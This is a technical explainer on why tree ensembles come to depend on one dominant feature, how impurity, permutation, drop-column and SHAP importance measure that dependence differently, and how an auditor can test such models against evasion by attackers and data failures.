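# Dominant features in tree ensembles: measuring the dependence, testing it against manipulation and failure, and reducing it

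## How tree ensembles come to depend on one feature

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both are used mostly on tabular data, where each row is an item such as a loan application, card payment, email or file, and each column is a feature. A feature is an input variable, such as the age of a web domain. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists fraud and malware detection among the critical applications that run on large boosted-tree systems. In both applications, fraudsters or malware writers have a reason to make the model fail.

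A tree ensemble may have hundreds of features available and still base most of its decisions on one of them. A feature is dominant when a much larger share of the model's decisions depends on it than on any other. The usual training algorithms readily produce dominant features because they choose the locally best split at each step, and the same feature tends to be chosen repeatedly near the top of the tree.

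### Trees and the limits on their size

A decision tree sorts rows by a series of tests called splits. Each split compares one feature with a fixed threshold and sends the row down the left branch if the feature is below the threshold and down the right branch otherwise. A leaf is a node with no further split, and it holds the prediction. Stanford's *Tree-based Methods*, a set of lecture slides, includes a small tree that predicts the salaries of baseball players. The split at the top, the root, separates players with fewer than 4.5 years in the major leagues from the rest. The newer players all land in one leaf with a prediction of 5.11, the mean logarithm of salary among the training players there. The others are split again at 117.5 hits in the previous year and land in leaves with predictions of 6.00 and 6.74. A tree that predicts a class works the same way, except that each leaf predicts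 the most common class among its training rows.

In this tree, the number of hits has no effect on the prediction for a newer player. Years of experience affects every prediction because every row passes through the root.

Two settings limit how far a tree can grow. The depth limit caps the number of successive splits in one tree; the baseball tree has depth 2. A tree of depth h has at most 2^h leaves, so depth 6 allows 64, according to *Ensembles*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn. The minimum leaf size is the smallest number of training rows a leaf may hold, and the algorithm rejects any split that would leave fewer on either side.

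Random forests and boosted trees usually limit tree size very differently. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew his trees to maximum size and did not prune them. XGBoost, a popular boosting library, stops at depth 6 by default. Its nearest equivalent to a minimum leaf size, min_child_weight, is easy to misread because it sets a minimum for the second derivative of the training loss, summed over the rows in a node. With squared error, this sum is the number of rows. With the logistic loss usual for yes/no problems, each row adds only p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that row. The default value of 1 therefore requires four rows where that probability is 50%, and about a hundred where it is 99%.

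### From one tree to many

A random forest algorithm grows a few hundred trees, each on a new training set drawn with replacement from the original rows. Each draw misses about a third of the rows, so the trees differ somewhat. The forest outputs the class that most trees predict, or the average prediction if the target is a number. This procedure is called bagging. Breiman added random input selection, in which the algorithm considers splits on only a small random group of features, drawn anew at every node. A common group size is the square root of the number of features, which gives 4 out of 13 in the heart-disease data that the Stanford slides use.

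Gradient boosting builds its trees one at a time. For a numerical target, the algorithm starts from a prediction of zero and fits a small tree to the errors (the residuals). It then adds a scaled-down copy of that tree to the model, recomputes the residuals and repeats. The model's output is the sum of all the trees. For classification, the trees fit the gradient of a loss function instead of residuals, and a final function converts the sum into a probability.

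### Why the strongest feature takes the root

Tree-growing software uses a greedy search because finding the best possible tree is impractical beyond small cases. The problem is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*. At each node, the software tries every available feature with every threshold, scores the resulting splits and keeps the best one. It then moves on to the two branches and never revises an earlier choice.

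A common score for classification is the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are in a node. If p is the share of one class, the impurity of a two-class node is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a node with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix. The algorithm averages the impurity of the two branches, weighted by their row counts, and picks the split with the lowest average.

In a small example, half the websites are malicious and half are harmless, and there are three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, for which "yes" points to a malicious site. A points to the correct class for 88% of the sites in each class, and B and C each do so for 75%. The features are also independent given the class, so among malicious sites, for example, B is correct equally often whether A is right or wrong.

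The root starts with an impurity of 0.5. Splitting on A gives two equal-sized branches, each with an 88/12 class mix and an impurity of 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.211. Splitting on either B or C leaves an impurity of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. The tree therefore splits on A at the root, because this reduces impurity more than twice as much as splitting on B or C.

The lead wouldn't have to be wide, though. Each node splits on only one feature, so the search picks the best one, however small its margin. Suppose A were right 76% of the time, and B and C 75%. With 100,000 training rows, that difference is about five standard errors, so A would still be chosen for the root almost every time.

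### How the choice repeats across trees

Resampling the rows does little to change this. In a resample of 1,000 rows, A's real lead of 13 points over B is more than seven standard errors, so a bagged ensemble of any ordinary size will have A at the root of every tree. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), a credit default paper, states more generally that when there is one very strong predictor and several weaker ones, most or all bagged trees use the strong one in the top split.

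Trees that begin alike tend to be wrong on the same rows, and averaging cannot cancel errors that the trees share. Breiman showed that the error rate of a forest is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees (for two classes, the average share of correct votes minus the share of wrong ones) and ρ is the average correlation between trees. The bound is loose, as he acknowledged. If every tree copied A, s would be 0.76 and ρ would be 1, so the bound would be 0.73 when the true error is 0.12. But the bound does depend on the right quantities. Adding trees lowers neither the correlation nor the limit to which the forest's error converges.

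Random input selection reduces the repetition but does not remove its cause, because the greedy comparison is unchanged wherever the strongest feature is a candidate. If each node considers m of p features, that feature is missing from a fraction (p − m)/p of the splits on average, as *A path in regression Random Forest looking for spatial dependence* (2023) explains. With 4 features out of 13, it is a candidate at about 31% of the roots.

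In boosting the repetition has a different source. XGBoost by default offers every feature to every tree, and it scores a split by how much the split reduces the loss. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give the formula as

½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

Here G is the sum of the first derivatives of the loss over the rows in a node, and H is the sum of the second derivatives. The subscripts mark the left and right branches, and λ and γ are penalties on large leaf values and on extra leaves. Because the derivatives depend on the model so far, splits on a feature reduce the loss less as earlier trees capture its signal. This decline is slow because the algorithm adds only a fraction of each new tree, called the shrinkage, which is 0.3 by default.

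The three-feature example shows how slowly this happens. We code the classes and features as +1 and −1, use squared error and single-split trees, and set both penalties to zero. A split's score then rises with the average product of the feature and the residual.

| Before tree | A | B and C | The tree splits on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | A |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | A |
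| 4 | 0.26 | 0.31 | B or C |

The first three trees all split on A. The values for B and C also fall over those rounds, although no tree has split on them, because B and C agree with A more often than chance, so the model already has part of their information. Chen and Guestrin describe shrinkage as leaving space for future trees to improve the model, but in this example the second and third trees use that space to split on A again.

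### Two rules with nearly equal accuracy

Even so, a tree that tests A first can still output the other class if B and C both indicate it, so the root split alone does not determine what the finished model depends on. Two simple models of the example data differ in this respect. The one-feature rule outputs the class that A indicates, while the majority rule outputs the class that at least two of the three features indicate.

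The one-feature rule has the same accuracy as A, 88%. For the majority rule, we add the probabilities of the cases in which two or more features are right. Because the features are independent given the class, the probability of each case is the product of the individual features' probabilities.

| Which features are right | Probability | One-feature rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.88 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4950 | right | right |
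| A and exactly one of B, C | 2 × 0.88 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3300 | right | right |
| A only | 0.88 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0550 | right | wrong |
| B and C, but not A | 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0675 | wrong | right |
| exactly one of B, C, but not A | 2 × 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0450 | wrong | wrong |
| none | 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0075 | wrong | wrong |

The majority rule is right in 0.4950 + 0.3300 + 0.0675 = 89.25% of cases, and no other rule on these three features does better. When B and C agree against A, their combined odds are 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3 for A, so their answer is slightly more likely to be correct.

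The majority rule's gain of 1.25 percentage points in accuracy is easy to miss. On a test set of 1,000 rows, the one-feature rule would score higher by chance about one time in eight, and a team that had to pay for each input might reasonably prefer it anyway. But the accuracy figures don't show how differently the two rules behave. They give different answers on 12.25% of cases, and reversing the value of A always reverses the one-feature rule's output but reverses the majority rule's output only when B and C disagree.

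The pattern also occurs beyond toy rules. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a simulation with 300 data points, two features and a set of polynomial classifiers. Among the classifiers that fit the data well, some rely heavily on the first feature and others rely on it far less. An auditor therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy which features it relies on, and needs to measure that separately.

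### Prediction, dependence and control

People call a feature "important" for at least three reasons, and an audit goes wrong if it mixes them up.

How predictive a feature is depends on the data. For example, B predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time, whether or not a model uses it.

A model's dependence on a feature is a property of that trained model, and it can differ from how well the feature predicts. The one-feature rule does not depend on B, even though B predicts rather well. A model can also keep depending on a feature that stopped predicting anything some time after training. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes much the same distinction for explanations of models. An applicant wants to know why the model made its prediction, whereas a scientist with biological data wants to know which variables matter in nature, and a method that serves one may mislead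 the other.

Who sets a feature's value, and how hard it would be for them to change it, are facts outside both the data and the model. The operator of a phishing site can buy a domain that someone else registered years ago, but a loan applicant would find it much harder to alter a repayment history in another bank's records. Ordinary split scores don't account for these differences. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten data points and a single split that classifies 80% of them correctly. Many of the points lie close to the threshold, and if an adversary may shift each point by a small fixed distance, the split's accuracy can fall to zero.

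An attacker can directly exploit a model's dependence on a feature only by changing that feature. If the model's prediction depends on A and the attacker can set A, one change is enough, and A is a single point of failure. Under the one-feature rule, changing B has no effect on the prediction, however predictive B may be.

A dominant feature can fail by accident even if no outsider can alter it. If a supplier changes a file format or a sensor sticks at one value, every decision that rests on that feature becomes as unreliable as the faulty input. An auditor who clears the feature because no outsider can alter it has therefore addressed only manipulation.

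## Measuring how much the model depends on one feature

Most software for tree ensembles can report importance scores, but the usual scores often give conflicting results for the same model. An auditor who reads that a feature has "84% of the importance" first needs to know what the percentage is a share of. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026), an astronomy paper, computes four importance scores and rescales each one so that features can be compared within a single method. The percentages below are importance shares of the same kind, calculated by dividing one feature's score by the sum of all features' scores. Shares from different measures are not directly comparable.

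| Measure | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance, or gain | how much the training algorithm used the feature |
| Permutation importance | how much the fitted model's accuracy relies on the feature |
| Drop-column importance | how well other features could replace it after retraining |
| Average TreeSHAP value | how far the feature moves single predictions |

The three-feature example shows how far these measures can differ. Feature A indicates the correct class for 88% of the websites, and B and C each do so for 75%. We fit a tree of depth 3, which splits on A at the root, on B in both branches and on C in the four nodes below. Each of its eight leaves outputs the class that at least two features indicate, so the tree implements the majority rule and is right for 89.25% of the websites. We calculated all the figures from the exact probabilities, so none of the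 differences are due to chance.

### Impurity importance and gain

Each split on a feature lowers the average impurity of the training data by some amount, and impurity importance is the total of these amounts. For feature j it is

I(j) = Σ (n_t/n) × [ i(t) − (n_L/n_t) i(L) − (n_R/n_t) i(R) ]

The sum runs over all splits t on feature j. Here i is the Gini impurity, n is the number of training rows, and n_t, n_L and n_R are the numbers of rows in the node, its left branch and its right branch. The weights are the proportions of samples that reach each node, so a split at the root counts more than a split further down that reduces impurity by the same amount within its node (*Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, 2026). For a forest, the software averages the totals over the trees.

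In the example, the root split on A lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.211. The two splits on B lower it to 0.185, and the four splits on C to 0.155. The scores are these reductions, 0.289 for A, 0.026 for B and 0.031 for C, so A's share is 84%. B and C are equally accurate and count equally in the majority rule, so their scores differ only because B comes earlier in the tree. About a tenth of C's score comes from splitting nodes where A and B already agree, which makes the leaves purer without changing any output.

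Boosting libraries use the reduction in training loss instead of the reduction in impurity, and call it gain. They also offer other scores under similar names. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2022) lists split count (how often the trees split on the feature) and cover (how many training rows pass through those splits). In the example tree, A's share is 14% by split count, because it has one of the seven splits, and 33% by cover, because every row passes through one split on each feature. XGBoost's "total_gain" option returns the sum over all of a feature's splits, while "gain" returns the average per split. Averaging the example's impurity reductions per split would give A a 93% share. An importance chart that doesn't name the option is therefore of little use to an auditor.

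### Permutation importance

Permutation importance needs only a fitted model and some labelled rows. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, set out the procedure. The auditor records the model's accuracy on rows outside the training set, shuffles one column among those rows, runs the same model again and notes the drop. She then restores the column and moves on to the next. As a formula,

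P(j) = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss with the original data

Each tree in a random forest trains on a resample that leaves out some rows, and those rows are suitable for this measurement. *ShadowVIMP*, a paper on selecting variables with random forests, describes how the software predicts each of these "out-of-bag" rows using only the trees that did not train on it. One shuffle gives a noisy result, so Adler and Painsky shuffled each feature twenty times.

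Shuffling A in the example leaves it right half the time. The majority rule is then right whenever B and C are both right (56.25% of sites) and half the time when exactly one of them is right (37.5% of sites). Accuracy falls from 89.25% to 75%, a drop of 14.25 percentage points. Shuffling B or C instead lowers it to 81.5%, a drop of 7.75 points. A's share of the three drops combined is 48%. Under the one-feature rule, shuffling A would lower accuracy by 38 points, and A's share would be 100%.

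The drop in accuracy is smaller than the share of decisions that change. Shuffling A changes the majority rule's output for 18.75% of sites. The output goes from right to wrong for 16.5% of sites and from wrong to right for 2.25%, so accuracy drops by 14.25 percentage points. Both figures are worth recording because the share of changed decisions can be measured without labels and includes changes that happen to correct an error.

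### Drop-column importance

To calculate drop-column importance, the auditor removes a feature, retrains the model and measures the loss in accuracy. Statisticians also call this "leave one covariate out". Parr and colleagues describe the result as a "ground truth" for feature importance, against which auditors can compare scores that take less computation.

That description fits only one meaning of importance. Another is how much accuracy drops when the model is retrained without the feature. Without A, the best rule for the example is right 75% of the time, so A's score is 14.25 points, the same as under shuffling. Without B, a retrained model would do best to follow A, which is right 88% of the time, so B's score is 1.25 points, compared with 7.75 under shuffling. The fitted tree relies quite heavily on B, but a new tree could be almost as accurate without it. If B's data feed breaks,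 the tree in service will lose the 7.75 points until someone retrains it.

A's share under this measure is 85%, close to its impurity share of 84%, but the agreement here is a coincidence. Drop-column scores also take a lot of computation, because every feature requires a new training run, and they vary from run to run. Adler and Painsky recommend many repetitions. Parr and colleagues fix the random seed, which removes one source of variation but leaves the result dependent on that seed.

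### TreeSHAP averages

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features. They apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The value of feature j for one row is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes j. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the row's values and the others take values from a set of background rows. The weights make φ(j) the average change in output from adding j, over all possible orders of adding the features.

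In one example, features A and B indicate that a site is malicious and C indicates that it is harmless. The tree gives the site a 0.88 probability of being malicious, compared with 0.50 for an average site. A raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.78 when added first, from 0.60 to 0.93 after B alone, from 0.40 to 0.66 after C alone, and from 0.50 to 0.88 after both. Of the six possible orders, A comes first in two, last in two, and second in two (once after B and once after C), so its average increase is 0.319. B's average is 0.149 and C's is −0.088, and the three add up to the 0.38 difference between this site and an average one.

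With hundreds of features, there are too many sets of features to enumerate, but TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in a manageable time. Auditors usually average the absolute values over many rows to get one score per feature. In the example, A scores 0.289 and B and C score 0.116 each, so A's share of the total is 55%.

A's share depends on which output we explain. It falls to 36% if we explain the final class, coded as +1 or −1. When B and C both contradict A, the tree still gives A's class a probability of 0.45, but the class output is simply the opposite class. Anyone reporting SHAP values should therefore state whether they were computed for probabilities, classes or, as is common for boosted trees, the raw sum before it is converted to a probability.

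It should also state how the software filled in the missing features. Sun, in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, notes that drawing them independently from background data can create unrealistic rows, while drawing them conditionally on the known features lets credit pass between correlated features. Sun calls the average absolute value "merely heuristic" because it leaves out the true outcomes, so a feature can move predictions a long way in the wrong direction and still score highly. That is a defect for someone trying to predict well, but less of a problem for an auditor who wants to know what moves the model's output. The auditor should be more concerned that SHAP and TreeSHAP sometimes fail to identify the features that carry the signal, which *Local MDI+* (2025) reports from earlier work.

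### Why one tree gives such different shares

| Measure | A | B | C | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| Impurity importance | 0.289 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 84% |
| Permutation importance | 0.1425 | 0.0775 | 0.0775 | 48% |
| Drop-column importance | 0.1425 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 85% |
| Average absolute SHAP, probability | 0.289 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 55% |
| Average absolute SHAP, class as ±1 | 0.441 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 36% |

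The gap between 84% and 48% arises because the features overlap, as each helps predict the same underlying class. A is at the root, so its impurity score includes everything it has in common with B and C, while their scores include only what is left. If we rebuild the tree with B at the root, C below it and A at the bottom, every site still ends in a leaf with the same three answers and the same output, but A's impurity reduction falls from 0.289 to 0.145 and its share from 84% to 42%.

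Shuffling gives both trees the same scores because it depends only on their outputs. A decides the majority only when B and C disagree, which happens at 37.5% of sites. The impurity score at the root is not limited to those sites, because the algorithm makes that split before it splits on B or C.

The permutation score is the better starting point for measuring how much a deployed model relies on a feature. The impurity score describes how the training algorithm built the trees, so two models with identical outputs can have very different impurity shares for the same feature. The impurity score is still useful as a first look because it takes almost no extra computation.

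### Features with many values

Impurity importance also favours features with many distinct values. Such a feature offers many possible splits, and the best of many useless splits often looks good on the training rows by luck. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues tested this with 120 rows and five features, none of them related to the outcome. One feature was continuous and the others had between 2 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, the Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and the ones with many categories. Permutation scores averaged close to zero for all five, as they should, but varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so that feature could appear important by chance in a single forest.

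Boosted trees have the same bias. Adler and Painsky simulated 6,000 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical features, which had 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. Only the feature with 10 categories predicted the outcome. In LightGBM, Microsoft's boosting library, that feature received 42% of the gain, 55.3% of the average SHAP values and 95.4% of the permutation importance. In CatBoost, another library, which treats categories differently, it received 91% of the gain-like score. Average SHAP values are therefore also biased, although people often choose them as the more principled measure.

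To check importance scores on any dataset, Parr and colleagues add a column of random numbers, retrain the model and see where the column ranks. In a random forest that predicted interest in New York rental listings, scikit-learn's default impurity scores ranked the random column above the number of bedrooms, while permutation importance ranked it last.

To correct this bias, Strobl and colleagues recommend choosing each split feature with a statistical test and growing the trees on subsamples drawn without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a debiased impurity score that takes about as long to compute as the standard one. For SHAP, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) penalises features whose apparent importance is unstable. In its simulation, this lowers the scores of useless features with many values, though the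 paper does not claim to remove the bias fully.

### Training rows and new rows

An auditor should do more than correct such a score, because the model may really depend on a useless feature. Adler and Painsky give the example of an Amazon dataset with 32,769 rows, used to predict whether an employee should get access to a resource. The resource identifier has 7,518 different values. All three standard boosting programs they tried gave the identifier a high score, but LightGBM and a conventional gradient-boosting program predicted better without it.

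The fitted models split on the identifier, so a different identifier could change a decision, although someone who wants to learn what determines access would call those scores inflated. Permutation scores on new rows can miss this kind of dependence. If a model has memorised noise, shuffling the noise changes many outputs but corrects about as many as it spoils, so accuracy hardly changes. Adler and Painsky similarly argue that importance measured on training rows indicates how much the model relies on a feature, while importance measured on new rows indicates how much the feature contributes on unseen data.

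Comparing a feature's permutation scores on training and held-out rows can help detect overfitting. In the Amazon data, the identifier's score was far higher on the training rows, which suggested overfitting before anyone retrained the model. The count of changed outputs also helps, because it stays high for a memorised feature whatever the labels are.

By default, gain is computed only from the training rows. Sun shows that a feature's total gain in a boosted tree is essentially the inner product of the training labels and the feature's contributions to the predictions, so fitting noise in those labels increases a feature's gain. Sun's alternative score applies the same formula to data outside the training set, and it generally separated relevant from irrelevant features better in his simulations.

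### Shuffled rows that could not exist

Shuffling one column breaks its relation to the others. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling would test the model on pregnant men. The model has no training data for such rows, so its output depends largely on how the trees happened to divide the region without data. A later version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

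Their main simulation had 2,000 rows and an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had weight 1. When two of these five had a correlation of 0.9, a random forest's permutation scores ranked both above the other three, and often above a feature with weight 1.2. A linear model on the same data ranked the features in the correct order.

Hooker and Mentch explain the forest's behaviour with a smaller case, where the outcome depends on x1 alone and x2 merely correlates with it. The data form a band along the diagonal. To predict a point in an empty corner, each tree uses a leaf that reaches back to the band, and some of those leaves meet it at high values of x1 and others at low values. Shuffling x2 can move a row into that corner and change its prediction substantially, although x2 is irrelevant to the outcome. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional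 variable importance for random forests*, identify a second cause in the training algorithm, which tends to select correlated features.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. They first convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, so that the new values stay within the observed range. Restricted scores measure only the information missing from the other features. In the same ten-feature problem, a feature's true restricted score falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when it has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature.

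The choice matters more for some models than for others. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted several models to the well-known Boston house-price data. In a linear regression with interaction terms, one feature's score fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling, and one house worth 8.8 units received a SHAP value of 448 for its tax rate. The random forest was much less affected. Forests average the training outcomes in their leaves, so their predictions stay within the range of those outcomes for any input. In our three-feature example, shuffling within groups of sites that have the same values of the other two features raises A's share only from 48% to 53%.

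For an audit, unrestricted shuffling has an advantage that Hooker and Mentch's argument does not address. It can produce the kinds of mismatched rows that errors and attacks create. A broken data feed can put an old value next to current ones, and an attacker who changes one feature has no reason to preserve its correlation with the rest. The model will still score these rows, even if they are rare or absurd. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* concludes from a simulation study that whether the higher scores of correlated features count as a bias depends on the application. An auditor can use the unrestricted score to estimate what happens when one input goes wrong, and the restricted score to estimate what that input adds to the others. Both scores should exclude shuffled rows that neither an error nor an attacker could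 produce.

### Copies and correlated features

Suppose that A appears in the data twice, for instance as a domain's age in days (A1) and its registration date (A2). If half the trees in a large forest have A1 at the root and half have A2, each followed by B and C as before, the forest makes the same decisions as the original tree.

Each copy now has an impurity score of 0.144, half of A's former score, and a share of 42% instead of 84%. Its average SHAP value is also half of A's. Shuffling A1 produces a tied vote whenever B and C disagree and A1 conflicts with A2. If the forest settles ties at random, shuffling either copy lowers accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, less than the 7.75 points for B or C. If 51% of the trees used A1 instead, shuffling A2 would change nothing, and shuffling A1 would lower accuracy by the full 14.25 points. Drop-column importance is zero for both copies, since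 a retrained model can use the other one. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) warns that highly correlated features can mask each other's contribution in permutation scores.

The risk has not changed, because anyone who buys an old domain changes both columns at once, and reversing both still reverses the output for 37.5% of sites.

The auditor can deal with this by scoring the copies as a group. For permutation importance, she shuffles both columns in the same order, so that each row still gets a matching pair. For drop-column importance, she removes both columns. For impurity importance, she adds the copies' scores. For SHAP, she adds the copies' values within each row before taking absolute values. Each group score equals A's original score.

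Features should be grouped by who controls them and where they come from, with correlation only as a hint. In the example, B and C have a correlation of 0.25, too low for a correlation filter to group them. But they belong in a group if one action changes both, such as copying a legitimate site's page. Shuffling B and C as a pair lowers accuracy by 25 points, compared with 14.25 for A. Reversing both changes the output for 62.5% of sites. So although A scores highest on most of the single-feature measures, B and C together are a greater weakness if one action can change both.

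Boosted trees can divide importance among near-copies less evenly than the forest above. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the first feature chosen from a correlated group keeps an advantage in later rounds because it still fits the residuals slightly better than the others. They simulated a group of five equally important features with correlation 0.9 and measured the largest SHAP score as a fraction of the group's total. This fraction grew steadily as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results.

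Chance may determine which feature a model depends on most. On a breast-cancer dataset where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, Caraker and colleagues retrained their models with new random seeds and compared the importance rankings. With the usual procedure of choosing the best single model, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.376. Averaging SHAP values over independent models raised it to 0.925. But this average describes a collection of models, and the deployed model may still depend heavily on one feature in a correlated group. An auditor can use the spread between runs to learn how arbitrary the ranking is, but should still test the deployed model.

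### Features that settle a single prediction

An average score can hide that a model uses different features for different rows. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest*, use logic to find which features determine a given prediction. They translate the forest into a formula, then add the row's feature values and the false statement that the forest outputs some other class, which creates a contradiction. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, then finds a minimal set of feature values that still produces the contradiction. As long as those features keep their values, no change to the other features can alter the prediction.

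Across six datasets, these sets contained between 13% and 57% of the features on average. In a bank-loan dataset, three of the 11 features typically determined the decision. The computation took between half a second and 70 seconds per row, so an auditor would probably apply it to a sample of rows.

The set is always A alone in the one-feature rule and always has two members in the majority rule. In the majority rule, if B and C disagree, the set must include A, and if B and C both contradict A, the set is B and C. When all three agree, any two of them will do. The solver returns only one set when several exist, so A could appear in 37.5% to 87.75% of the sets, depending on which ones it returns. This makes a count of how often a feature appears unreliable, and the size of the sets is more useful. If many predictions have a set with only one member, no other feature can correct those predictions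 when that member is wrong.

### Summarising concentration in one number

Once an auditor has a score for every feature or group, they can summarize how concentrated the scores are. The top-1 share is the highest-scoring feature's share of the total score, and the top-k share is the combined share of the k highest. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one feature has the entire score and 1/p if p features score equally. Its inverse can be read as an effective number of features.

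| Scores | Top-1 share | Top-2 share | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 84% | 92% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Permutation | 48% | 74% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Impurity, A in two copies | 42% | 84% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Permutation, A in two copies | 26% | 52% | 0.25 | 4.0 |

All four rows describe models with the same outputs. Adding a copy of A makes the model seem much less dependent on one feature, so the summaries should be computed from groups of features. They also need a rule for the small negative scores that permutation gives useless features by chance; Adler and Painsky count these as zero.

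Whether a feature's share exceeds a fixed alarm threshold, such as 50%, can depend on the importance measure. In the example, the alarm would flag A under impurity importance, drop-column importance and SHAP values for probabilities, but not under permutation importance or SHAP values for classes. A share also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A feature that accounts for 80% of a total loss of one percentage point matters less to accuracy than one that accounts for 40% of a loss of 30 points. And the same share may belong to a feature that anyone can change for a few dollars or to one that nobody outside the bank can change.

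Justifying a danger threshold would require evidence that models with shares above it fail or are successfully attacked more often than models with shares below it, when the measure and groups are fixed. Without that evidence, the threshold is a convention. Shares are more useful for comparing versions of the same model over time, provided the measure, test rows and groups stay the same.

### An order of work

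1. List who supplies each feature, who can change it and at what cost. Put features into one group if a single action or a single failure would change them together.
2. Compute total gain or impurity importance as a quick first look, and write down the exact option. If retraining is cheap, add a column of random numbers and treat features that score below it as noise.
3. Shuffle each group at least twenty times on rows outside the training set. Record the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the share of outputs that change. Repeat this on training rows, and investigate any group that scores much higher there.
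4. Look at a sample of the shuffled rows. If many of them could not arise even from an error or an attack, repeat the test with restricted shuffling and report both results.
5. Compute TreeSHAP values on held-out rows, and state the output explained and the background data. Look at the costliest decisions one by one as well as at the averages. A normal-looking explanation does not clear a suspicious row, since, as Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, point out, attackers can sometimes change a prediction and leave its explanation looking the same.
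6. Retrain without each leading group, using several random seeds, to learn how well other features could replace it. Retrain the full model with the same seeds to see how much the ranking moves by chance.
7. Report the raw scores next to the shares, with the top-1 share and the Herfindahl index for each measure. Select the groups for the attack and failure tests by how many outputs they change and how easily they can change or fail, even if their importance share is modest.

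## Testing whether an attacker can exploit the dominant feature

To test whether a dominant feature is a security problem, the auditor changes correctly classified inputs in ways that a real attacker could, and records how much effort it takes to make the model misclassify them. Researchers call such changes evasion. The test is needed because importance scores don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to change a feature.

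The auditor first lists what an attacker can change, then tests the dominant feature alone, and then searches across all features for the easiest change that evades the model. The full search is necessary because that change may not involve the dominant feature.

### What an attacker can change, and for how much

For each feature, the auditor writes down who can set it, which values they can give it, and how much money or effort each change takes. The direction of the change matters too. The operator of a phishing site wants it to look harmless, so the auditor starts with changes toward values typical of harmless sites.

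Money is often a poor measure of how hard a feature is for an attacker to change. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, use time instead. They assign one unit to a change that the attacker can make within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, and four units to one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic. They cite earlier measurements showing that the median phishing campaign lasts under 21 hours, so a change that takes weeks is of little use to most attackers. These values are rough, but their order matters more than their exact size.

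If one action changes several columns, as buying an old domain does, the auditor should count its cost only once. The search must also keep dependent columns consistent with one another, or it will return websites that nobody could build.

The auditor must also decide how much the attacker knows. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, set no limit on this because they wanted a worst case that holds for every attacker, which is a sensible default for an audit. Omitting an action from the list of what the attacker can do is a more serious mistake than assuming too much knowledge. An extra action can lower the minimum effort needed to evade the model but never raise it, so an incomplete list can make the model look safer than it is.

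### Sweeping the dominant feature alone

In a sweep, the auditor takes each malicious row that the model detects and runs the model with the dominant feature set to every value the attacker can reach, holding all other features fixed. Trees only compare features with thresholds, so if the ensemble uses K different thresholds on a continuous feature, they divide its range into K + 1 intervals, and all values within an interval give the same output. The auditor therefore needs to test only one value per interval.

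In the three-feature example, suppose the operators of all malicious sites set A to its harmless value. Under the one-feature rule, which copies A, all the sites that were previously detected escape. The majority rule detects 89.25% of malicious sites before the change and 56.25% after it, because B and C must now both indicate a malicious site. The share of previously detected sites that escape is therefore 1 − 0.5625/0.8925, or 37%. If the operators instead set only B or only C to its harmless value, 26% escape.

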